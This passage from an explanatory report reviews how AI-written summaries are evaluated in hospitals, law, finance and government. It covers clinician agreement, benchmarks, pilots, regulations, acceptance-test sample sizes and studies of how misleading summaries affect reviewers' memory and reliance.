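### Disagreement among clinicians

Clinicians' judgments also vary. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 Belgian clinicians evaluated the same 30 summaries, answering 33 questions about the content of each. The letters were altered versions of real Dutch-language discharge letters. Missing information was the most common error. The medication section had the most hallucinations and the least agreement among clinicians.

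The researchers measured agreement between pairs of clinicians with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each flag five of 100 sentences, but never the same ones. They agree on the 90 sentences that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 90%. Chance alone would produce 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. High raw agreement can therefore mean little when errors are rare. In the Belgian study, the median kappa between two clinicians was 0.36, even though some of the questions were easy ones about layout.

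Some of this disagreement is about what a reader needs. Using more annotators can make the average score more stable without resolving whose needs the summary should serve.

### Key facts chosen by physicians

Asking a narrower question can reduce the disagreement. In Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues' *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2026), senior physicians at Stanford read the discharge summaries of 30 hospital patients and chose three facts from each that a good summary must include. One was that a patient would return the following week to have a small skin cancer removed. Ten language models then decided by majority vote whether a new summary included each fact and, in a separate vote, whether it contradicted the fact.

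The researchers compared these votes with those of seven physicians. For summaries written with GPT-4o, the models' majority agreed with the physicians' majority at a kappa of 0.81. A single physician agreed with the majority of the other six at 0.67. As a group, the models were therefore at least about as reliable as one physician on this question. Each model alone agreed with the physicians less than the group of ten did, so the result does not show that a single model is as reliable as a physician.

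For summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the models' advantage over the single physician was only 0.02, with a margin of error from 0.11 below the physician to 0.15 above. The evidence for this second system is weaker because the possible shortfall of 0.11 exceeds the 0.10 that the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

The same paper introduces MedAgentBrief, a method for writing discharge summaries. A model drafts the summary from the admission note and the last progress note. It then goes through the other progress notes in order, adding important information and tagging each addition with its source. A final step checks for unsupported statements and turns the tags into links. With GPT-4o, summaries written with this method included 65% of key facts, compared with 48% for a single prompt, but cost more to produce.

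Even in the better result, a third of the facts that physicians considered essential were missing. Some of these may not have been in the notes, because the physicians took them from discharge summaries by the treating doctors, who might have known more than they had recorded in the notes. Contradictions affected 10% to 25% of the facts, depending on the system. One summary said that a patient had started the blood thinner apixaban, when the patient had switched to it from another blood thinner. A doctor who reads that summary won't know that an earlier treatment may have failed.

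The method uses only three facts per patient, so it cannot detect other omissions. It also needs a human-written summary or a physician's list to start from.

### The Stanford pilot

Stanford then tried MedAgentBrief with 11 hospital physicians for ten weeks, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to TechTarget, the system wrote drafts every night and emailed them to the physicians, who could use or ignore them. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the most common problem was missing information (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%), while invented content was rare (2%). Many of the missing items were events after the overnight draft or laboratory results that were not in the notes, so a summary can be faithful to the notes the model received and still be out of date by morning.

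Time savings were small and not statistically significant. Average burnout fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but a before-and-after change in such a small group could have other causes. One physician told Stanford Medicine (2026) that she had not saved much time but valued a draft that included a patient's anemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but mattered to the patient's primary care team.

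The tool remained in routine use for six months after the pilot. Stanford turned it off in April 2026, before introducing a similar tool from the supplier of its record system. The researchers now plan to develop a way to evaluate vendors' tools.

### Comparisons with human-written summaries

A model's error rate is easier to judge when compared with that of the people who would otherwise write the summary. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared computer-written and clinician-written summaries for 401 newborns in intensive care at a hospital in India. Clinicians divided a discharge summary into 72 fields, such as the duration of antibiotics or the highest bilirubin value. An automatic judge scored each field 0, 0.5 or 1 for accuracy, completeness, usefulness for further care, coherence and support in the record.

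| Errors in 401 summaries | Written by the system | Written by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1,010 | 2,703 |
| Unsupported statements | 31 | 54 |
| Contradictions | 43 | 112 |

The system looks much better than the clinicians, but the comparison favored it in several ways. GPT-4o mini wrote the system's summaries and also judged them, while clinicians only designed and validated the scoring rules. The researchers revised the system's prompts 15 times in response to its omissions, whereas the clinicians had written their summaries as part of their ordinary work. Some statements counted as unsupported in the clinicians' summaries may also describe things the clinicians saw but never entered in the record.

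Vital signs, such as blood pressure and temperature, accounted for over half of the difference in omissions. Clinicians may have left them out because the next doctor had little use for them. The gap was much smaller for medications (409 omissions compared with 489) and smaller still for test results (332 compared with 350). Many of the 72 fields did not apply to a given baby or could not be scored, so each quality score is based on only about 7 or 8 fields per patient.

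The paper also reports contradictory results for avoiding hallucinations. The system scores better in the tables (0.95 compared with 0.78) but worse in the discussion (0.692 compared with 0.738).

Studies with human judges found smaller differences. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), which covered 100 hospital stays, reviewers liked the physicians' and the model's summaries equally. The model made more errors, mainly omissions and inaccuracies, but physicians were just as likely to include unsupported statements, according to Healthcare Innovation. The researchers suggest that physicians may have added information that was not in the earlier notes.

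*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) compared 292 pairs from a Dutch hospital. The physicians' summaries were slightly more complete and the model's slightly more concise, with no significant difference in correctness. These similar average scores did not reflect a larger difference in trust. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the model's, so at least one reviewer did not fully trust 13 of the physicians' summaries and 43 of the model's.

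### A tool inside the hospital record

*Activated, Not Audited* (Idem Labs, 2026), which argues for independent testing, reports that hospital staff use the chart summaries in Epic's medical record software more than 16 million times a month. It also estimates that 70% to 80% of AI tools in hospitals arrive as features switched on by default, without a formal selection process.

In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated one of Epic's tools in a system of seven hospitals. An automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. Yesil Science's headline, *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), uses this figure, which could be misread as the share of summaries containing a hallucination. Summaries averaged about 60 statements, of which about seven were flagged, so most summaries probably had at least one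 flag.

These may not all have been hallucinations. The researchers had physicians check the detector's labels on five summaries, and the physicians disagreed with about nine of 295. If the same disagreement rate held in the other summaries, the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, or nearer 15% if they were all missed errors. Five summaries are too few to rely on either figure.

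Even so, seven flagged statements per summary is far more than the 0.42 hallucinations per note in Asgari and colleagues' study, so the choice of unit does not explain the gap. Real hospital records are much longer and messier than transcripts of mock consultations, and a detector may flag statements that a doctor would accept.

Yesil Science also reports that the tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, and describes this as ignoring more than 94% of the record. Many notes in a hospital record repeat earlier ones, so the tool may have missed much less than 94% of the important information. But a physician cannot judge how much it missed from a summary that does not list the notes it used.

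The researchers also had the tool summarize the same case again. The two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. In some of the other pairs, the summaries may simply have included different details, which would make each one incomplete but not false. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

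Hospitals can collect feedback more easily with a rating button. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), physicians rated 133 of 208 summaries positively and 75 negatively. Their written comments included complaints about missing information, excessive length and hallucinations. This feedback can reveal common complaints, but a physician may approve a fluent summary without checking it against the record.

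### Rules and guidance

The legal requirements for a summarizing tool depend largely on whether it counts as a medical device. In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Links to source notes make this review easier. Developers of exempt tools do not have to show the Food and Drug Administration evidence of accuracy before selling them, so much of the testing and monitoring is left to vendors and hospitals.

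Voluntary guidance fills part of this gap. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from CHAI, a US coalition on AI in health care, recommends tests for tools that retrieve information from patient records, including tests of how accurately they extract medications, doses and laboratory results. Garewal (2026) reports in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, also has certification rules for AI.

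In England, the National Health Service published guidance in April 2025 on tools that take notes during consultations. Under the guidance, a tool that also summarizes is likely to be a medical device, which the supplier must register with the UK regulator. Suppliers and health care providers must both document the clinical risks and how they control them. A standard way to rate such risks is on a grid of likelihood and harm. The guidance also calls for monitoring the tool in use and for clinicians to check its output before acting on it.

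The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 generally requires an outside body to assess software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product after sale. A tool that only shortens a record may fall outside these rules, depending on its intended purpose. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements for record-keeping and human oversight for AI in devices that need an outside assessment. People must be able to understand, monitor and override the system, but a clinician does not have to sign every summary. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so these requirements may have changed.

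## How summaries are evaluated in law, finance and government

Errors in legal, financial and government summaries may be harder to undo than errors in medical ones, because a doctor who doubts a summary can usually examine the patient again. A lawyer may lose the right to appeal if a summary leaves out a deadline, and an investor may buy shares if a summary reports a loss as a profit. When a government office runs one system on thousands of files, even a low error rate affects many people, most of whom never see the summary. Legal evaluators therefore look mainly for missing facts and conditions, and financial evaluators for wrong figures. Government trials often measure time saved and the effect on decisions.

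### What a legal summary must keep

A summary of a judgment has to separate the holding, which is the conclusion that decides the case, from what the parties argued. It also has to keep dates, exceptions, who must do what, and whether the case is over. Suppose the agency rejected the claim in the claim file and the claimant sued. A careless summary of the (invented) judgment could go wrong like this:

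| In the judgment | In the summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The agency argued that two weeks of work showed she could do her job | "Her two weeks of work showed that she could do her job" | A party's argument appears as the holding |
| The court set aside the refusal and ordered a new hearing | "The court awarded her benefits" | Wrong procedural status |
| The agency must hold the hearing by June 1 | "She must request a hearing by June 1" | Wrong party |
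| The order does not cover the months before March | "The order covers her whole claim" | Lost exception |

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if its source supports it for the right jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. In one example, a person asks whether they have 30 days to appeal a judgment in a case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The usual limit in federal civil cases is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. A summary of the rule that omits this exception would mislead this person.

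Invented case citations are a separate problem. *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection* tracks court filings that cite nonexistent cases, which models usually invent when writing from memory. Looking up the citation in a database exposes the error, but it would not reveal a problem with the summary above, because the judgment is real.

In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), annotators separately assess the facts, the judge's reasoning and the citations that a model extracted from a judgment. They list the relevant citations themselves before seeing the model's list, so they can notice what the model left out.

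### Legal tools compared with lawyers

In February 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared four legal tools with lawyers. For the summarization task, law firms supplied 20 documents with requests such as a one-paragraph summary of a new rule. The firms also listed the facts that correct answers had to contain, 197 in all. The lawyers received the same instructions as the tools and did not know they were taking part in a test. A language model checked whether each answer contained the facts required for it.

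| | Required facts included |
|---|---|
| CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | 77.2% |
| Harvey Assistant | 72.1% |
| Oliver (Vecflow) | 62.4% |
| Vincent AI (vLex) | 58.9% |
| Lawyers | 50.3% |

The scoring may have favored the tools. Longer answers tended to score higher, and because the score counted only required facts, unsupported extra statements did not lower it. The scoring also weighted every fact equally. One summary of a rule on reporting suspicious transactions included the 30-day deadline but left out the $5,000 threshold. It scored 75%, although a firm that relied on it would not know which transactions to report.

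Vals AI gives margins of error of 3.0 to 3.6 points, which match one standard error for 197 independent checks. A 95% margin would be about twice as wide, or wider if answers tend to miss several facts from the same document. CoCounsel's lead over Harvey could therefore be due to chance, as could Vincent AI's lead over the lawyers, but the top two tools' leads over the lawyers are too large to be due to chance. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and LexisNexis did so after Vals AI had written the report, so the published scores may overstate how well tools on the market perform. At least one of the vendors was also a Vals AI customer.

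The tools also did well on long documents, most of them scanned. On 30 questions about six court transcripts, Harvey scored 77.8% and the lawyers 53.7%. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that AI was ahead again in an October 2025 follow-up, but that study tested legal research, not summaries of supplied documents.

Models look weaker when compared with careful human summaries. Dou and colleagues compared the models' summaries with ones by experts who followed strict guidelines and spent one to four hours on each case. The five best models scored above 0.6 out of 1 on the legal basis, details of the judge and basic case information such as when the case began, but only about 0.4 to 0.5 on court rulings and the factual background. This doesn't contradict the Vals AI result, because Vals AI graded lawyers against lists from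 other lawyers, while Dou and colleagues treated the human summary as correct, so no model could outscore it.

Dou and colleagues also found that 78% of the expert summaries contained facts that their 26-item checklist did not cover, such as "The case is closed." An evaluation based on the checklist alone could accept a summary that presents a finished case as pending.

Some courts run their own tests. In the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 volunteer judges used AI agents in their work for four months. The court also tested the agents with 90 artificial questions it had prepared. Such questions can have known answers, but they may be tidier than a real case file.

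### Units, periods and signs in finance

In a financial report, the meaning of a number depends on text that may be far away from it. Suppose a company's table is headed "in thousands" and shows a net result of (4,210) under "three months ended June 30". Parentheses mark a negative number, so the company lost $4.21 million in that quarter. A summary could misreport this in three ways:

| Summary | Error |
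|---|---|
| "A loss of $4,210" | Unit: too small by a factor of 1,000 |
| "A profit of $4.21 million" | Sign |
| "A loss of $4.21 million in the first half of the year" | Period |

All three keep the digits 4, 2 and 1 in order, so a program that only looks for matching digits might accept them. A better check records each figure's company, measure, amount, unit, period and sign, and compares each of these with the source.

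*FAITH* (2025) tests whether models can report such figures. The model must fill in a number removed from the text of an annual report, using the surrounding text and tables. The original number is the correct answer, so no one has to grade the result by hand. The main dataset covers 453 large US companies, according to *FAITH Hallucination Benchmark*, and the tasks range from looking up one value to calculations with several steps. Models make more errors as the tasks get more complex. Saying "profit margins narrowed" in a summary requires a calculation with several steps, even though the phrase contains no number.

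### PHANTOM

Other financial tests measure whether a detector can find a wrong answer. Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM*, presented a benchmark of this kind at the NeurIPS conference. They built its examples as follows:

1. They took chunks of about 500 tokens from four kinds of US company and fund filings: annual reports, reports of current events, summary prospectuses for funds, and proxy statements, which inform shareholders before a vote.
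2. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a faithful and a hallucinated answer to a question about each chunk.
3. Human experts checked a subset of these examples.
4. The researchers surrounded each chunk with real filing text until the input had 2,000 to 30,000 tokens. They placed the chunk at the beginning, middle or end.

Given the question, the text and one answer, the detector checks whether the text supports the answer. Because the question and answer stay the same, the design separates the effects of length and position.

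Detection got worse as the text grew longer. *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)* (Thrift, 2026), a blog post for an accounting software company, gives F1 scores for the original 500-token chunks of 0.916 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.882 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before answering, and 0.848 for a version of the same Qwen3 model that does not. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did little better than guessing. Llama's score is hard to interpret because Llama also wrote the answers. Training on PHANTOM's examples helped small models considerably.

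A detector could also do well on PHANTOM by flagging long answers, without reading the filings. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0.

Chen, Zhu and Wang then had a model write new hallucinations of nine kinds, confirmed them in a separate check, and measured how many a detector missed. These are seven of the nine:

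| Kind of hallucination | Missed |
|---|---|
| Regulation or legal duty | 5.3% |
| Number | 6.8% |
| Date or period | 11.1% |
| Name of a company or person | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| In the style of PHANTOM's own examples | 46.8% |

The detector caught most wrong numbers but often accepted wrong conclusions. The number category groups units and signs together, so a detector might still be poor at one of them. Text length had no measurable effect on the miss rate. The exact rates are uncertain because elsewhere the paper reports 100% accuracy for the same detector on dates and periods.

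The detector was right 80.2% of the time and a revised version 95.6%, but these figures are less informative than they look because 3,654 of the 4,085 usable answers were hallucinations. A program that flagged every answer would have scored 89%. The revised detector also received the correct answer for comparison, which a bank checking a new summary would not have.

Extra information can also mislead a detector. *FinReflectKG -- HalluBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested detectors on questions about annual reports and added irrelevant or wrong facts in structured form. Chen and colleagues report that this lowered most detectors' scores, by up to 84% on one measure, and that model judges relied more on the structured facts than on the report's own text. Anyone whose checker relies on a table of extracted figures should test the table first.

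### Asylum interviews and public consultations

In an early government trial in 2024, Australia's securities regulator had staff and Llama 2 70B summarize five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know a model had written some of the summaries scored the human ones at 81% and the model's at 47%. The model is long out of date, and later trials have taken place in everyday casework.

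The UK Home Office tested a tool that summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) reports that technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers in two offices then logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing the transcript. Quality reviewers approved a similar share of the decisions in both groups.

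The pilot does not show how an inaccurate summary would affect a decision, because specialists removed the ones they found before caseworkers saw them. Caseworkers would receive those summaries if the Home Office dropped the screening, but keeping it would take specialists' time and offset some of the 23 minutes saved. The evaluation also combines inaccuracies and omissions in one figure without grading their severity, so the 9% could include both a misspelled town and a missing account of torture.

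To keep the pilot simple, its designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries. Some caseworkers said they saved less time as a result. In a survey, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries and only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. These percentages are consistent with the first survey, which had 26 replies, so 23% would be six people.

*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the UK campaign group Open Rights Group, raises the question of how the errors were spread across nationalities and languages. The rate for interviews in one language could be much higher than the 9% average. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality but accepts that the pilot was too small to test other groups fully. EIN, an immigration law service, reports a legal opinion that applicants do not see the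 tool's output or learn that the Home Office will use AI. They therefore have no chance to point out mistakes.

Public consultations need a different kind of summary because officials want to know what thousands of people said. The UK government's tool Consult identifies themes and assigns each response to them. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Its F1 score was 0.76, and its ranking of themes nearly matched the experts'. Reviewers left the assigned themes unchanged for 60% of responses, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. However, the rankings could nearly match even if the tool missed rare points, such as a legal flaw in the proposal that only three of 5,000 responses identify.

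In another exercise, Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The comparison overstates Consult's advantage because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

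Reviewers who see a tool's suggestions may also judge differently from reviewers who work without them. The UK Department for Transport evaluated its own consultation tool both in a blind test against human analysis and in a live pilot where reviewers could amend the tool's output.

### Acceptance testing

An office that wants to use a summarizing system needs to know how it performs on that office's own files. An acceptance test is a trial with a pass mark that the office sets in advance. For disability claims, it could work like this:

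1. The office draws random files from each document type, such as typed records, scanned letters and interview transcripts.
2. Two examiners grade each summary separately against the file, without knowing whether the system or a colleague wrote it. A third settles disagreements.
3. They rate each error's severity on a fixed scale, as in the clinical studies. A serious error is one that could change the decision.
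4. The office compares the number of serious errors with the pass mark.

Suppose the examiners find no serious error in 300 summaries. If the true share of summaries with a serious error is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The office can find the highest plausible rate by setting that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If examiners find no serious errors in a sample of 300 summaries, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 1%. An office with 50,000 files a year could still have up to 500 summaries with serious errors. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 summaries with no serious errors. This calculation assumes that examiners notice every serious error. If they notice only 80%, the limit for the sample of 300 rises to about 1.25%.

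A pass mark of zero errors will also reject many good systems. Allowing an error or two makes the test fairer but requires a larger sample:

| Serious errors allowed | Summaries needed for a 1% limit | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The limit is looser for each document type than for the whole sample. If 100 of the 300 files are scanned letters and none of their summaries has a serious error, the true rate for scanned letters could still be 3%. Equal samples from each type also need weighting. Suppose the examiners find one serious error in 100 summaries of typed files, four in 100 of scanned files and six in 100 of interviews. If these types make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the office's work, the overall rate is:

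0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 4% + 0.10 × 6% = 2.1%

The unweighted figure, 11 errors in 300, would be 3.7%.

A test result applies only to the version tested. A new model, prompt or text recognition program can change the error rate, and a vendor may update its model without much notice. After any such change, the office should rerun the old test files to see what changed, and add new ones in case the developers have adjusted the system to the old set. It should also keep a log for each summary, with the source file, the recognized text, the prompt, the model version, the original output and any edits. If a claimant later disputes a lifting limit of 40 pounds, the office can use the log to check whether the scanner, the model or an examiner introduced it.

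### Sampling what nobody read

Lawyers already have a method for estimating what a search missed. In legal discovery, each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, often from a collection too large to read in full. Software ranks the documents, and lawyers review the ones most likely to be relevant. When they stop, they can draw a random sample from the unreviewed documents. The share of relevant documents in that sample is called the elusion rate.

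Suppose the lawyers have found 40,000 relevant documents and left 500,000 unreviewed. If 30 of 1,500 documents sampled from the unreviewed set are relevant, the elusion rate is 2%, so the lawyers have probably missed about 10,000 relevant documents. They have therefore found 40,000 of about 50,000, a recall of about 80%, although the elusion rate alone would have made the search look nearly complete.

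An office can use the same method to sample the pages that a summary does not cite, and check whether each contains something the summary wrongly left out. If 1.2% of the sampled pages do, a 300-page file with 290 uncited pages would have about 3.5 such pages on average. Several of these might repeat the same missing fact. The method works less well for a single file than for a large collection, because one missed page, such as the one about her work in April, can matter more than all the others.

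### Rules for banks, courts and public bodies

US bank regulators' guidance on testing models does not cover language models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the sentence that excludes generative AI. Even for the models the guidance covers, regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, according to KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026), but they will when weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the agencies' request for information on generative AI as planned. For now, a bank that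 uses a language model to summarize loan files has to choose its own sample size and pass mark for testing the summaries.

Record-keeping rules apply no matter what tool wrote the text. As of 2025, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission required brokerage firms to keep business communications for at least three years. The rule covers a summary that a broker emails to a client, but it does not require the firm to keep the prompt or test the summary's accuracy.

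Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its factual claims. The signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, those claims have evidentiary support or are likely to have it. The rule does not specify how to check a summary. *Judicial use of generative AI*, by NCSC, which advises US state courts, recommends more rigorous checks for riskier uses.

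The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that judges in England and Wales now have access to Microsoft Copilot, together with judicial guidance. The UK tax judge Christopher McNall disclosed in a ruling that he had used AI to summarize documents. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that he had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate and took full responsibility for the decision. The case suited this approach because it was a narrow disclosure dispute that he decided on paper, without a hearing.

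The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they help authorities examine asylum claims or help judges research facts and law. It exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, which might include summarizing an interview. A provider that relies on this exemption must document why the system qualifies.

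## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Many rules for hospitals, courts and public bodies leave the final check to a person, such as the clinician who signs the note. How well this works depends on the kind of error and on how much of the source the person reads.

### What a reviewer has to do

Here is what an examiner would have to do to find five of the errors in the bad summary of the claim file, if that summary cited pages:

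| In the summary | How the examiner could find the error |
|---|---|
| "Tests confirmed these limits (page 203)" | Open page 203 and see that it has no results |
| "Fractured a vertebra (page 88)" | Open page 88 and compare the wording |
| "Fell on March 13 (page 61)" | Find page 4, which the summary does not cite |
| "Has not worked since the fall" (no page cited) | Search the file for any work after the accident |
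| No mention of the missing Appendix C | Read page 203 and look for the appendix |

The first two checks take about a minute each, although the examiner has little reason to open page 88 if "fractured a vertebra" sounds plausible. To find the other errors, she would have to read pages that the summary gives her no reason to open. Reading all 120,000 words at 240 words a minute would take more than eight hours, and the summary would then save her very little time.

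Reviewers who know the case have an advantage in catching errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 written comments on chart summaries. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than hallucinations. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate". But these comments include only the errors that the physicians noticed.

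### An experiment on memory

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether a wrong summary changes what people remember. If it does, reviewers who attended a meeting or interview may be less able to check its summary from memory. The details below come mainly from SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026).

The researchers used two 25-second animated videos in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The videos differ mainly in that one shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each video five times, for a total of 20 summaries. The researchers asked for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, without speculation.

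Every summary contained between seven and 21 mistakes. The summaries left out an average of 51.6% of the central details, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Critical inaccuracies appeared in 65% of the summaries, and invented material, such as extra vehicles, appeared in 60%. The length requirement may have encouraged some of the additions, since 300 words is a lot for 25 seconds of video, but it can't explain why 19 summaries left out the collision.

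In the second part of the study, people watched one of the videos and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary, then answer 12 two-choice questions about the video. The researchers had edited the summaries so that some named the right road sign and others the wrong one. Of the 331 people who finished, 328 passed the attention checks.

| Question | Summary read | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
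| Stop sign or yield sign? | Accurate | 83.6% |
| Stop sign or yield sign? | Misleading | 44.8% |
| Day or night? | Either | 96.6% |

People who guessed would have been right half the time, so the misleading summary must have led some people to the wrong answer. The gap of 38.8 points suggests that about four in ten people would have chosen whichever sign was in their summary. The summary may have changed some people's memory of the sign, while others may never have noticed the sign and believed the text. Because one group read an accurate summary and the other read a misleading one, the gap combines the help from the accurate summary with the harm from the misleading one.

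The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that this made no difference, nor did participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it.

### From video to documents

The error rates from the first part do not apply to documents. A model has to interpret moving images before it can describe them, and the study covered only two short animations and one prompt. The memory experiment is more relevant, but its participants could not watch the video again, whereas an examiner can reopen page 61. She may also have no memory of the file to distort, because she is reading the summary instead.

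The closest parallel is a person who checks a summary against memory alone, such as a doctor who approves a note hours after the visit or an official who reviews a summary two days after interviewing a claimant. If the summary says that the claimant "has not worked since the fall", the official may come to remember her saying so.

A similar effect occurs when the original is a text. In *Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-written police report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired readers' memory of the incident and changed how they judged it, especially among people who identified strongly with the police.

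The researchers also tried two safeguards, having people actively look for errors in the report and showing them the police camera footage. The paper describes these as largely effective, but the researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), mentions only "partial protection". Both safeguards are practical for documents, since an examiner can look for errors as she reads and return to the source before relying on a statement.

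Asking a chatbot about the file may be riskier than reading a summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which 180 people read an article. Some then read an AI summary of it, and others discussed it with GPT-4o. In half of these cases, the researchers had the AI mix in false information. The MIT Media Lab reports that misleading conversations produced significantly more false memories than misleading summaries. Because the false information was deliberate, the experiment does not show how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead people.

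### Confident and hedged wording

The wording of a statement can also influence whether a reviewer checks it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, with 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…". For each question, they chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

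In a separate test, the researchers had models answer exam questions and measured how often replies with strongly confident wording were wrong. Multiplying this error rate by the share of confident replies that people relied on gives what they call overreliance risk. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Language | People relied on confident replies | Confident replies that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
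|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but people took Japanese hedges less seriously, so the extra hedging did not protect them. An office that works in several languages would therefore have to test the wording of its hedges in each one.

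The last column is an estimate, because the reliance figures and the error rates come from different questions. People might also rely less on a reply about a disability claim than on one about the capital of Kiribati. The hedges in the study expressed the model's own uncertainty, so the study does not show how readers treat a hedge from the source, such as a radiologist's "possible fracture". The study also reports that people rely on plain statements even more than on confident ones. Most sentences in a summary are plain statements, so readers can accept an error even without a word like "definitely".

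Hedges can still help. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which first-person hedges lowered people's trust in an AI system and made their answers more accurate. General warnings seem to do less. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A misleading AI-written article affected people's reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it, and a disclaimer did not reduce the effect. A stronger warning about AI lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting the specific false information did. A line at the top of every summary saying AI can make mistakes is therefore unlikely to protect an examiner from a wrong lifting limit. A flag such as "may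 be 40, check page 61" is closer to the kind of correction that worked, although none of these experiments tested such flags.

### Source links, passages and explanations

The best evidence for human review comes from experiments that made the source easy to check. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) linked phrases in GPT-4's summaries of medical notes to the matching passages. When a reader pointed at a phrase, the passage was highlighted beside it. Twenty people, mostly from a patient and family advisory council, answered questions about the notes, half of them with the links. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the person chose all the right ones.

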